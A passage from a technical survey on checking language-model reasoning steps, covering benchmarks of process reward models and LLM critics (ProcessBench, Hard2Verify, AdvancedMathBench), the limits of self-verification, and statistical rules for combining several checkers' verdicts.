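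SymDiag had an F1 of 70.7 at separating faithful from unfaithful chains on 240 human-checked chains, 30 from each of eight datasets. This was the highest score among the methods tested, which included a panel of language-model judges. An F1 of about 71 could mean, for example, that 29% of its flags were wrong and it missed 29% of the flawed chains. The test also counted any chain with a wrong final answer as unfaithful, so the score doesn't measure only how well SymDiag checks inferences.

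Translation errors also make it hard to interpret reports of how often models reason badly. Cao and colleagues found that formal checks disproved 39.3% of the steps in chains with right answers and 52.4% in chains with wrong ones. They see this as evidence that models often reach right answers through invalid reasoning. Some of the disproved steps may be invalid, but REVEAL's annotators judged 87.5% of logical steps correct. The gap is large, although the models and questions were different. The rates for right and wrong chains are also so close that a disproved step is only weak evidence of a wrong answer. If equal numbers of steps came from right and wrong chains, 57% of the disproved ones would come from wrong chains. To reduce noise from translation, Cao and colleagues discard formal proofs with unexpected results when they build training data.

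### Avoiding the translation

*SymStep* mostly avoids translation by having the language model write each claim in a fixed format that a program can parse with a simple pattern. It was designed for grid puzzles, such as working out which person owns which pet. The model makes one claim per turn, for example that Alice has the cat. A program keeps a list of the values still possible for each person and attribute. It rejects a claim if the value is no longer possible or if the claim would leave someone else with no options. When only one option remains, the program fills it in and works out the consequences.

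This guarantees that accepted claims never contradict one another, but not that they follow from the clues, because the program tracks the accepted claims and leaves it to the model to apply the clues correctly. If the model guesses that Alice has the cat, the program accepts the guess unless the claims accepted so far rule it out.

With Claude Haiku, SymStep solved 28 of 35 puzzles from ZebraLogicBench, a public collection. A second version, which also shows the model which open question has the fewest remaining options, solved 34. Haiku alone solved none, with or without written reasoning. That baseline looks too low, because 18 of the puzzles had only two houses, and a puzzle with two houses and three attributes has just eight possible solutions. The program that read the answers may be part of the reason, since the researchers found that it misread Claude Sonnet's longer answers and scored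 them all as wrong.

A smaller experiment tested the program's two functions separately, on six puzzles with three runs each. The model reached the correct solution in 72% of runs when the program only reported contradictions, and in 100% when it only gave hints. The model made no contradictory claims in the runs with hints. Failures without hints usually happened because the model went in circles, not because it had made a false claim. In these puzzles the program helped mainly by working out consequences and pointing to the next question, so SymStep's high scores are not good evidence about how many errors a consistency check catches.

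## Language models as critics

A critic can judge parts of an argument that the other checkers can't. If a solver discounts all twelve of Mr. Benson's tickets, a critic can notice that only two qualify. It can also judge whether a theorem applies to the problem and whether a proof covers every case. Its verdicts aren't guaranteed to be correct, so a builder needs to know how often critics miss errors and how often they object to correct steps.

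The simplest critic is a general language model prompted with the question, the numbered steps and an instruction to find mistakes. The alternative is a process reward model (PRM), a model trained to score steps. The name comes from its use in training solvers, where the scores serve as rewards. Early PRMs return only a number or a label for each step, while newer "generative" ones write an analysis first.

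### How ProcessBench works

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions to problems from four datasets, which range from grade-school sums (GSM8K) to olympiad problems (Omni-MATH). Twelve Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution or recorded that there was none. If the first three annotators disagreed, the researchers added up to two more, and they dropped the solution if no three agreed. In all, they discarded about 30% of the solutions, probably including many of the hardest to judge.

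A right answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning on hard problems. Among solutions with right answers, annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems.

A checker has to return the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none. Zheng and colleagues measure the share of flawed solutions in which it finds the right step (*E*) and the share of correct solutions that it recognises (*C*). The score is their harmonic mean:

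Score = 2*EC* / (*E* + *C*)

A checker that passes everything has *C* = 100% and *E* = 0%, so it scores 0. Papers call this score F1, although ordinary F1 uses precision, which depends on how common errors are. The table gives *C* and *E* for the easiest and hardest datasets, and the average score over all four.

| Checker | GSM8K: errors located | GSM8K: correct solutions recognised | Omni-MATH: errors located | Omni-MATH: correct solutions recognised | Average score |
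|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 88.9% | 97.9% | 74.8% | 91.7% | 87.9 |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 91.2% | 45.2% | 65.6% | 61.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72.5% | 96.9% | 28.2% | 90.5% | 58.0 |
| GPRM-14B (PRM, 2026) | 62.3% | 93.4% | 72.5% | 78.3% | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K (PRM) | 53.1% | 95.3% | 29.8% | 86.3% | 56.5 |
| Math-Shepherd (PRM) | 32.4% | 91.7% | 14.2% | 73.0% | 31.5 |

A checker can fail to locate an error by missing it or by flagging the wrong step. If it flags step 5 when the mistake is in step 3, it gets no credit, even though it rightly rejected the solution. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, measured both kinds of failure for a critic that couldn't see later steps. It located 49.2% of first errors, flagged the wrong step in 37.6% of cases and missed the error in 13.2%.

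GPRM is a generative PRM trained to judge each step using earlier verdicts and later steps. It scores well below o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024 that wasn't specifically trained as a critic. It also scores below Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, an older and larger PRM that reached 78.3. Training a small model to judge steps is worthwhile when compute is limited, but the training doesn't make up for weak reasoning.

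### Where a PRM's training labels come from

The two lowest scores in the table belong to PRMs of similar size trained on different kinds of labels. The better one was trained on PRM800K, where people labelled the steps. The other, Math-Shepherd, uses labels that come from sampling. A model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label reflects how often the model reaches the right answer. If six of eight completions succeed, the estimated success rate is 0.75.

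That number measures the chance of success from a step, not whether the step is correct, since a solver can recover from a wrong step or fail after a good one. Zheng and colleagues point out that the estimate also depends on which model writes the completions, and that many right answers on hard problems follow flawed reasoning. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) adds that models inflate the estimates when they reflect on their work, presumably because they fix the mistake being checked.

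The 25-point gap between the two PRMs may partly reflect their different base models. But *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports a very low ProcessBench score for a PRM trained on automatically generated labels, and its best result came from a model trained on many step annotations.

### Harder benchmarks

PRMBench consists of correct solutions from PRM800K into which a language model has inserted errors, and critics must judge every step. GPRM-14B scores 74.6 and o1-mini 68.8, but o1-mini scores higher on ProcessBench. GPRM's training may explain this, since its first stage used solutions with planted errors and its second used examples from PRM800K. As with PARC, performance on planted errors poorly predicts performance on natural ones.

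*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from errors that strong models made on their own. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad and Putnam problems, most of which required proofs. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it relied on an earlier error or lacked sufficient justification.

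| Critic | Correct steps flagged (false alarms) | Wrong steps passed (misses) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.9% | 21.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5.5% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 10.5% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.6% | 89.9% |

The weakest critics have the fewest false alarms because they mark almost everything as correct. Llama-3.3-70B's score for locating the first error fell from 58.0 on ProcessBench to 2.5 on Hard2Verify, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's fell from 78.3 to 37.3. Someone who tests critics only on easier problems, or measures only their false alarms, could choose one that catches almost no errors on hard problems.

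GPT-5's miss rate per step overstates how often it fails to detect that a solution is flawed. A critic that overlooks an error will often also pass the steps that depend on it, and each of those counts as another miss. GPT-5 flagged no steps in 10 of the 158 flawed solutions, and at least one step in 6 of the 42 correct ones.

GPT-5's false alarms would matter more in ordinary use. About 42% of the steps in Hard2Verify are wrong, so roughly 91% of GPT-5's flags were justified. If only 5% of steps were wrong and its error rates stayed the same, GPT-5 would raise about 39 justified flags and 54 false alarms per 1,000 steps.

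*AdvancedMathBench* reports newer results, from July 2026, for critics that judged 888 university-level proofs. The rates are for whole proofs. The researchers kept proofs on which another model's verdicts had varied, so the test is harder than a random sample of proofs would be.

| Critic | Valid proofs rejected (false alarms) | Invalid proofs accepted (misses) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 21.1% | 26.7% |
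| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 62.1% |

No critic in this table is best on both measures. GPT-5.5 suits someone who wants to find every error, though it rejects a fifth of the valid proofs. Someone who has to act on every flag might prefer Claude Opus 4.8.

### The errors that strong critics miss

*AdvancedMathBench* analyzes 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted. Of these, 74 had reasoning errors, such as unjustified leaps, circular arguments and false claims, and 25 had structural faults, such as an incomplete argument. These counts don't show which kind of error is hardest to catch, because reasoning errors may simply have been the most common.

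Other sources also report that critics overlook gaps. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) compared a verifier based on gpt-oss-120b with GPT-5.4 and examined 17 disagreements by hand. The verifier was wrong in 13, and in 10 of those it had accepted a solution that left out an important step. Pandit and colleagues describe two flawed proofs that the critic Seed-OSS-36B passed. One established a claim at a single point and then used it as a general identity, and the other divided the problem into cases and left one out.

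Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, describe two ways this happens. Sometimes the critic works through the argument and repeats the same mistake. In other cases it works out the missing justification itself and then passes the proof as if the justification had been there. They illustrate both with gpt-oss-120b but report finding them in all the models they studied.

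The second failure is a problem for an ensemble because a more capable critic can fill larger gaps in a proof. Unless the prompt makes clear that the proof itself must contain the full argument, the critic may pass an incomplete proof because it can supply the missing steps.

### Objections to correct steps

GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and *AdvancedMathBench* attributes 94 of those rejections to excessive strictness. The model treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless choices of notation as serious errors. In most of these cases, it probably identified a real feature of the proof but wrongly concluded that this invalidated the argument.

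The checking agent in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) rejected a valid proof that divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The stated condition on the matrix allows those entries to be zero, but specialists take for granted that they are positive in this setting. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) reports similar objections from a critic used on economic theory, including mismatched conventions and demands for unnecessary generality. Its author treats every objection as a lead for a person to follow up.

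Prompts can greatly change the rate of such objections. Naik and colleagues gave six models the same proofs with three different prompts. One prompt required a strict step-by-step evaluation. It brought misses close to zero for most models, but mainly by making them reject more proofs, including correct ones. The average of GPT-5.2's accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on flawed proofs fell by as much as 27.3 points. A published error rate therefore applies to a specific combination of model and prompt, and a builder who changes the prompt needs to measure the critic again.

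### Design choices

GPT-3.5 did poorly at checking whole chains of reasoning in 2023, which led many builders to check one step at a time. Later results suggest showing the critic the whole chain but requiring a verdict on each step. When Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step rather than just the number of the first wrong one, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for locating the first error rose from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5's from 69.7 to 75.7. Seed-OSS-36B's score fell from 45.2 to 33.6, so a prompt that helps strong critics may hurt weaker ones.

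Later steps are useful context too. When Zhang and colleagues let their critic see the rest of the solution, the share of errors for which it flagged the wrong step fell from 37.6% to 15.7%. They attribute the drop largely to detours that looked wrong at first but turned out to be useful. A critic that interrupts the solver can't have this context unless the system first generates a continuation.

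In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) use a language model to rewrite a proof as self-contained blocks, each with its premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. A critic then checks one block at a time. In one olympiad proof, a lemma established that a set can't contain both *d* and −*d*, but a later step treated it as proving that all the nonzero elements had the same sign, which is a stronger claim. The critic caught the error when the lemma's exact wording was included among the premises.

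On Hard2Verify, GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the wrong steps whether it checked whole proofs or proofs rewritten as blocks, after eight runs with each, but it raised fewer false alarms with blocks. Blocks also helped it find more of the known errors in 100 mathematics papers. Long arguments seem to benefit most, although the rewriting can introduce or remove errors, as can translating an argument for a logic solver.

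Splitting a proof into sentences isn't enough on its own. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, a version that only checked sentence by sentence failed on both valid and invalid proofs, as did the versions that read the whole proof. The full agent found the flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and passed 8 of 11 valid ones. A perfect result on only 10 invalid proofs is still compatible with a true miss rate as high as 26%.

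A critic can correctly reject a proof but give the wrong reason. When *AdvancedMathBench* also required the right location and explanation, the share of invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 handled correctly fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore had an inadequate explanation, which would be little help to someone trying to repair the proof.

Critics also struggle to explain why a correct proof is correct. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses proofs that rewrite one expression into another. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 0.99 to 0.74 when it also had to explain each rewrite.

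A builder can require the critic to quote the words it objects to, and have code confirm that those words appear in the step. This would catch objections to things the solver never wrote, but not objections that are too strict. None of the benchmarks above tests this requirement on its own, so its effect on error rates is uncertain.

There is more evidence for requiring the critic to supply a correction. Naik and colleagues found a prompt that tells the critic to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair is more than trivial. This uses the model's tendency to fill gaps. In their example, the repair prompt led the critic to catch an incomplete case analysis that it had passed under the ordinary prompt. An arithmetic checker or a logic solver can sometimes test the corrected step as well.

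Nearly all of GPT-5.5's false alarms in that analysis were overreactions to small defects, so a severity score could remove many of them if the model can rate severity better than it judges validity. Barkallah and colleagues rate severity in a separate model call, which receives all the objections and a description of how strict to be. An author about to publish may want every typo flagged, while a system that rejects solutions automatically should ignore typos.

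**Repeated sampling.** Voting over several answers helps some critics far more than others. On ProcessBench, QwQ-32B-Preview's average score rose from 49.1 with a single answer to 71.5 with a vote over eight, while Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 55.1 to 58.0. For the single answers, the models always chose the most probable next word, which may have hurt QwQ in particular. On Hard2Verify, voting over as many as 16 quick answers hardly improved gpt-oss-20B's score, but letting the model reason for longer raised it from 59.7 to 70.9. Extra computation may therefore be better used on one longer answer than on many quick ones.

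A builder who mainly wants to avoid accepting invalid proofs can reject a proof if any run of the critic finds an error. *AdvancedMathBench* does this with eight runs of its trained verifier. The share of invalid proofs it caught rose from 77.0% with one run to 85.0% with eight, while the share of valid proofs it accepted fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the runs had made independent errors, only about 19% of valid proofs would have passed all eight (0.814<sup>8</sup>). The runs must have rejected nearly the same valid proofs each time, so a builder shouldn't count eight agreeing runs as eight independent checks.

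**Reference answers and other evidence.** Even the ProcessBench annotators hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. *ExComm* (2026) reports that a critic of tool-using agents is prone to misjudge their work without a reference, because it lacks intermediate results such as the output of a web search. However, a critic with a reference may reject a valid solution that uses a different method, a mistake that the Hard2Verify instructions warn human annotators about.

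A critic that has no reference should at least see the evidence the solver used. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tested several systems that judge whether an agent's work meets a list of 2,586 criteria. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, the best system wrongly rejected 44 criteria that the agent had met, and the worst wrongly rejected 1,093. The published precision figures imply that the agents had met about 1,790 criteria, so the false-alarm rates were about 2.5% and 61%. The two systems with the most false alarms read 2.3 and 5.0 million tokens, while the other three read at least 67 million. Other differences between the systems may have contributed, but the comparison shows that critics using the same model can differ greatly in quality.

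The best system also missed 21 of the roughly 790 unmet criteria, or about 2.6%. Checking work against explicit criteria is apparently much easier than finding an unexpected gap in a proof. A builder who can replace the instruction "find any error" with a list of specific questions will probably get more reliable verdicts.

### Can a model criticise its own work?

Using the solver as its own critic is convenient, and people have often assumed it should work because checking an answer is easier than finding one. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, using GPT-4 on tasks where a program can check an answer exactly: the Game of 24, colouring a graph so that no two connected points share a colour, planning how to stack blocks (Blocksworld), and the same kind of planning problem with the names disguised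 (Mystery Blocksworld).

GPT-4 proposed a solution and then judged it in a separate call. If it rejected the solution, it received its own criticism and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced the critic with an exact program. Another version kept the program but gave GPT-4 no feedback, repeating the original question until an answer passed. Each figure in the upper part of the table covers 100 problems.

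| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at the first attempt | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Solved with self-criticism | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Solved with exact checker, told only "wrong" | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Solved with exact checker, told the first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Solved with exact checker, no feedback, 15 attempts | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
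| Correct answers that GPT-4 rejected | 20.7% | 95.8% | 15.5% | 97.1% |
| Wrong answers that GPT-4 accepted | 10.4% | 6.5% | 18.6% | 0.5% |

Self-criticism made GPT-4 worse on three of the four tasks, mostly because the model rejected correct answers and replaced them with worse ones. In graph colouring, it rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions. Its criticisms often cited connections that didn't exist. A critic that rejected every colouring would have been right 76.4% of the time, compared with 72.4% for GPT-4.

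When right answers are rare, even a critic with moderate error rates can accept more wrong answers than right ones. In the Game of 24, about 5 of every 100 first answers are right. At the rates in the table, GPT-4 would accept 4 of those right answers and about 10 wrong ones.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from having many guesses and an exact checker, and that the content of the feedback matters little. Results on three of the tasks support this, but in Blocksworld GPT-4's success rate rose from 60% to 87% when the feedback identified the first error. The exact checkers also evaluated complete solutions to formal problems. Few steps in ordinary prose have such a checker, so a fallible critic is often the only one available.

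Later evidence is more favourable to self-criticism. In experiments by Bhat and colleagues, Qwen3-30B solved nearly all of its Game of 24 puzzles while criticising its own solutions, although most of that success may come from being a better solver. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training small models to check their own solutions made their checking much more accurate, and that the skill carried over to another model's solutions. This suggests that GPT-4 failed at least partly because it lacked such training.

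Training for the task can also produce a strong separate critic. *AdvancedMathBench* started from Intern-S2-Preview, a 35-billion-parameter model that caught 51.6% of invalid proofs. After training on expert annotations, and with eight runs per proof, it caught 85.0% and accepted 79.4% of valid ones. On the same 94 proofs, GPT-5.5 caught 80.0% of the invalid ones and accepted 63.2% of the valid ones. The trained model's performance depended heavily on the mix of training examples. When the researchers added difficult proofs, most of them flawed, the share of valid proofs it accepted dropped to 56.8%, and it recovered only after they added about 1,200 repaired proofs as positive examples.

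Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judge their own solutions. On nearly every problem, a model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had solved correctly. They take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But a critic that accepted every step would score the same as the solver, so a higher score shows only that the critic rejected more wrong steps than correct ones.

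Gemini 2.5 Pro was the worst at finding errors in its own solutions. GPT-5 also had the most trouble detecting Gemini's errors, so the cause may be that those errors are subtle rather than that Gemini has a particular weakness at checking its own work.

Skill at solving problems doesn't transfer fully to checking solutions. On 31 problems that *AdvancedMathBench* used for both tasks, models that wrote better proofs tended to reject more invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.78) but also to accept fewer valid ones (correlation −0.49). GPT-5.5 made structural errors in only 2 of its 94 failed proofs, yet as a critic it accepted 25 proofs with such errors from other solvers.

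## Combining the verdicts

Three checkers that each either flag a step or don't can produce eight patterns of flags, and a combination rule decides which patterns count as an overall flag. Depending on the rule, the same three checkers can raise 4 or 124 false alarms on the same steps.

### Three rules on one invented case

Suppose a set of 1,000 steps contains 50 wrong ones, and three checkers judge all of them. These rates are invented:

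| Checker | Wrong steps it flags | Correct steps it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic checker | 30% | 0.5% |
| NLI model | 40% | 8% |
| Critic | 65% | 5% |

For now, we count an abstention as not flagging and assume the checkers are independent. This means that among wrong steps, a flag from one checker makes a flag from another neither more nor less likely, and the same holds among correct steps. Real checkers share errors, so their figures would differ from those below.

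Let *a*, *n* and *c* be the rates at which the arithmetic checker, the NLI model and the critic flag steps. Three possible rules then flag these shares:

- any alarm: 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *n*)(1 − *c*)
- at least two of the three: *an* + *ac* + *nc* − 2*anc*
- the arithmetic checker alone, or the other two together: *a* + *nc* − *anc*

Each formula gives the catch rate when used with the rates for wrong steps, and the false-alarm rate when used with the rates for correct steps. Under the first rule, the ensemble flags 1 − 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.35 = 85.3% of the wrong steps, or 43 of 50. It also flags 1 − 0.995 × 0.92 × 0.95 = 13.0% of the correct ones, or 124 of 950. The table also includes a fourth rule, which ignores the NLI model.

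| Rule | Errors caught, of 50 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 43 | 124 | 26% |
| Arithmetic checker or critic | 38 | 52 | 42% |
| Arithmetic checker, or the other two together | 24 | 9 | 74% |
| Two of three | 21 | 4 | 83% |

A majority vote catches 42% of the errors here, compared with 65% for the critic alone, because it requires confirmation even for flags that are usually right. The third rule relaxes this requirement for the arithmetic checker only, and catches three more errors but raises four more false alarms.

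The strictest policy is to flag a step if any checker raises an alarm. VeryTrace applies this policy to whole chains by requiring every check to pass. At the policy's false-alarm rate of 13% per step, about 75% of correct ten-step chains would contain at least one flagged step, compared with about 5% under the two-of-three rule.

When the arithmetic checker abstains, a rule that requires flags from two of the three checkers becomes stricter, because both remaining checkers must then flag the step. A builder should set the number of flags required according to how many checkers judged the step.

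A vote also counts flags regardless of the reasons for them. If two checkers flag the same step for unrelated reasons, neither confirms the other. *Agentic Proposing* (2026), which generates new problems for training models, adds conditions to its vote for this or a similar reason. Three language models try to solve each proposed problem and judge whether it is valid. The system accepts the problem if at least two call it valid, their explanations mention no ambiguity, and either their answers match or a second audit explains the difference. This rule applies to problems rather than steps, but a step checker could similarly require two flags to concern the same claim.

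### What each error costs

A builder can choose among the rules by assigning a weight to each kind of error. If a miss has weight *M* and a false alarm has weight *F*, a rule's total is *M* times its number of misses plus *F* times its number of false alarms. The next table shows this total for the invented case, with *F* set to 1.

| Rule | Miss costs 1 | Miss costs 2 | Miss costs 10 | Miss costs 30 |
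|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 131 | 139 | 197 | **344** |
| Arithmetic checker or critic | 64 | 77 | **175** | 420 |
| Arithmetic checker, or the other two together | 34 | **60** | 268 | 786 |
| Two of three | **33** | 62 | 295 | 876 |

Each rule is the best choice for some ratio of the harm from a missed error to the harm from a false alarm. Flags raised only by the NLI model bring the most false alarms per error caught. Adding them to the "arithmetic checker or critic" rule catches 5 more errors but raises 72 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. That may be true for a medical dosage but probably isn't for a homework helper.

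### Combining scores

Many critics return a score instead of a flag. Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) argue in *VERDICT* that averaging these scores, the obvious way to combine them, hides disagreement. Scores of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7 have the same mean as 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, but in the second case one critic rated the step as probably bad.

Their method works on single steps, which makes it unusual among the methods in this section. A model that reasons about images proposes several possible next steps. Three other language models score each one from 0 to 1: one for whether the image supports it, one for whether it follows from the earlier steps, and one for whether it is relevant. The method then moves each score towards the others:

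*s<sub>i</sub>* = (mean of the other adjusted scores + λ<sub>*i*</sub> × raw score) / (1 + λ<sub>*i*</sub>)

A higher λ keeps a judge's adjusted score closer to its raw score. Sinha and colleagues set λ to 1.5 for the image judge, 1.0 for the logic judge and 0.8 for the relevance judge. The three equations have a single solution, so no training is needed. A step passes if the mean of its adjusted scores is above 0.6 and their average distance from that mean is below 0.1.

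For raw scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, the adjusted scores are about 0.80, 0.55 and 0.77. Their mean of 0.71 is high enough, but their average distance of 0.11 is too large, so the step fails. Three scores of 0.7 pass. The adjustment always preserves the mean only if all three λ values are equal, although the paper states that it never changes the mean. In this example, the mean rises slightly from 0.70. Across six benchmarks, Sinha and colleagues report gains of up to 5.95 points over the same model without checking.

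The spread test can only turn a pass into a rejection, so one low score works much like a veto. This suits a system with several candidate steps, because rejecting a good one does little harm when another is available. It is less suitable for a mixed ensemble, since an arithmetic checker and a relevance critic assess different things and should disagree on a step like Mr. Doe's $400 bill. The researchers also chose the λ values by intuition about which judge deserves the most trust, but measured error rates would be a better basis.

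### An early experiment with weighted averages

*General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting*, the source of the concert-ticket example, tested a weighted combination in 2024. Falcon-40B, now outdated, wrote 40 chains for each problem and also checked them. The test measured how often the chain with the highest combined score had the right final answer.

The score came from three rounds of averaging:

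1. For each step, the researchers sampled several binary verdicts from a checker and averaged them, which gave a number between 0 and 1.
2. For each checker, they took the geometric mean of these numbers over all the steps. With *k* steps, that is the *k*th root of their product.
3. They took a weighted mean over the checkers. Relevance, arithmetic and consistency each had a weight of 1. Perplexity, which is low when the model finds a text likely, had a weight of 2.

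The geometric mean is a compromise between an ordinary average and the score of the worst step. If four steps score 1 and a fifth scores 0.2, the ordinary average is 0.84, the minimum is 0.2 and the geometric mean is 0.72. With nineteen perfect steps and one at 0.2, the geometric mean rises to 0.92, so a doubtful step lowers the score of a long chain less than that of a short one. The last round of averaging is more lenient. A chain that fails the arithmetic check completely but gets perfect scores on everything else still scores 4/5, so a fluently worded chain can score well despite a false sum.

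The table gives the percentage of correct final answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on Coinflip, where the solver has to keep track of a coin as each person in a series either turns it over or leaves it alone.

| Checkers used to select a chain | GSM8K | Coinflip |
|---|---|---|
| None (random chain) | 29.2 | 58.7 |
| Relevance | 33.4 | 53.6 |
| Consistency | 33.5 | 49.2 |
| Arithmetic | 35.6 | not used |
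| Perplexity | 41.5 | 73.4 |
| All except relevance | 48.0 | 64.9 |
| All | 45.9 | 64.0 |

On GSM8K, every checker helped on its own, and the full set did better than any single checker. Dropping the relevance checker improved results further. On Coinflip, the full set did worse than perplexity alone, and the consistency and relevance checkers each did worse than picking a reasoning chain at random. The relevance checker tended to mark down steps in which someone doesn't flip the coin, although the solver needs those steps to get the answer. Because the checker's weight was fixed at 1, this mistake had the same influence on every problem.

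Across all nine datasets in the experiment, selecting chains by the combined score beat random selection by 12.6 points on average, but beat selecting the chain with the lowest perplexity by only 1.4. Selecting by perplexity therefore gave most of the benefit without checking any steps.

The researchers also compared the checkers' scores with the judgements of eight human annotators. All the correlations were positive and statistically significant, but those for relevance and consistency were small. The annotators' agreement with one another varied widely. To test whether such weak checkers could explain the gains, the researchers simulated the selection with artificial scores. A correlation of 0.1 with human judgement raised the success rate from 19% to 23%, and a correlation of 0.25 raised it to 31%. So a checker can help pick the best of 40 chains even if its verdict on any one step is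 very unreliable.

### Weights from labelled steps

Bayes' rule replaces hand-picked weights with measured error rates. It starts from the odds that a step is wrong before anyone checks it. Each checker's verdict then multiplies the odds by a ratio:

odds after checking = odds before × *r*<sub>arithmetic</sub> × *r*<sub>NLI</sub> × *r*<sub>critic</sub>

Each *r* is the probability of that verdict on a wrong step divided by its probability on a correct step. In the invented case, the ratio is 0.30/0.005 = 60 for a flag from the arithmetic checker, 13 for one from the critic and 5 for one from the NLI model. If a checker doesn't flag a step, the odds that the step is wrong go down, but not by much for the arithmetic checker (0.70/0.995, about 0.70), because it misses most errors.

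Suppose the NLI model and the critic flag a step and the arithmetic checker doesn't. The starting odds are 50 to 950, or 0.053. Multiplying by 0.70, 5 and 13 gives odds of about 2.4 to 1, which is a 71% chance that the step is wrong. The same calculation covers all eight patterns:

| Checkers that flag the step | Wrong steps | Correct steps | Chance that the step is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3.9 | 0.02 | 99.5% |
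| Arithmetic and critic | 5.9 | 0.2 | 96% |
| Arithmetic and NLI | 2.1 | 0.4 | 85% |
| NLI and critic | 9.1 | 3.8 | 71% |
| Arithmetic only | 3.2 | 4.2 | 43% |
| Critic only | 13.7 | 43.5 | 24% |
| NLI only | 4.9 | 71.8 | 6% |
| None | 7.4 | 826.1 | 0.9% |

Given the costs, a step is worth flagging if its chance of being wrong is above *F*/(*F* + *M*). With equal costs the cutoff is 50%, so the ensemble should flag the top four patterns, which is the two-of-three rule. If a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm, the cutoff falls to 33% and the ensemble should also flag steps flagged only by the arithmetic checker. At 10 times the cutoff is 9%, which adds steps flagged only by the critic, and at 30 times it is 3%, which adds those flagged only by the NLI model. The four rules in the cost table are therefore the same weighted vote at four different cutoffs. With more checkers, or with scores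 instead of flags, simple rules can no longer cover all the useful cases, and the weighted vote is more practical.

The chance that a step is wrong also depends on how common errors are. If only 1% of steps were wrong, the pattern that gave a 71% chance of error would give 32%. If 20% were wrong, it would give 92%. A builder who sets the weights on hard problems and then runs the ensemble on easy ones will get too many false alarms unless they lower the starting odds of error.

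Bayes' rule handles abstentions naturally, as a third verdict with its own ratio. Suppose the arithmetic checker abstains on 60% of steps, whether they are wrong or correct. An abstention then has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds alone. A pass becomes more informative, because the checker passes 10% of the wrong steps and 39.5% of the correct ones. With flags from the other two checkers, the chance of an error is 77% after an abstention and 46% after a pass. A program that recorded both as "no flag" would report 71% for either. (Even this calculation takes independence for granted. If the critic objects to a misread question, correct arithmetic is no defence.)

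Measuring the rates requires labelled steps, and the most valuable rates are the hardest to measure. The arithmetic checker's ratio of 60 depends on its false-alarm rate of 0.5%, or about 5 steps in 950. A test set of that size could easily show 2 false alarms or 8. The estimated chance of error after a lone arithmetic flag would then be 64% or 31%, respectively, which fall on opposite sides of the 50% cutoff that applies when a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad.

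### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labels are expensive, but statisticians have long had a way to do without most of them. Weak supervision methods estimate how accurate several noisy judges are from how often they agree. They rely on the idea that independent judges agree more often than chance only because they are responding to the same truth.

In the invented case, the NLI model flags 96 of the 1,000 steps and the critic flags 80. If the two sets of flags were unrelated, they would coincide on about 7.7 steps. They actually coincide on 16.8, an excess of 9.1. Nobody needs a label to count this. If the checkers are independent in the sense above, the excess for checkers *i* and *j*, as a share of all steps, is

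excess<sub>*ij*</sub> = *p*(1 − *p*) × *d<sub>i</sub>* × *d<sub>j</sub>*

where *p* is the share of wrong steps and *d* is a checker's catch rate minus its false-alarm rate. Three checkers make three pairs. The excess is 0.00448 for the arithmetic checker and the NLI model, 0.00841 for the arithmetic checker and the critic, and 0.00912 for the NLI model and the critic. Multiplying the two values that involve the critic and dividing by the third cancels the other checkers:

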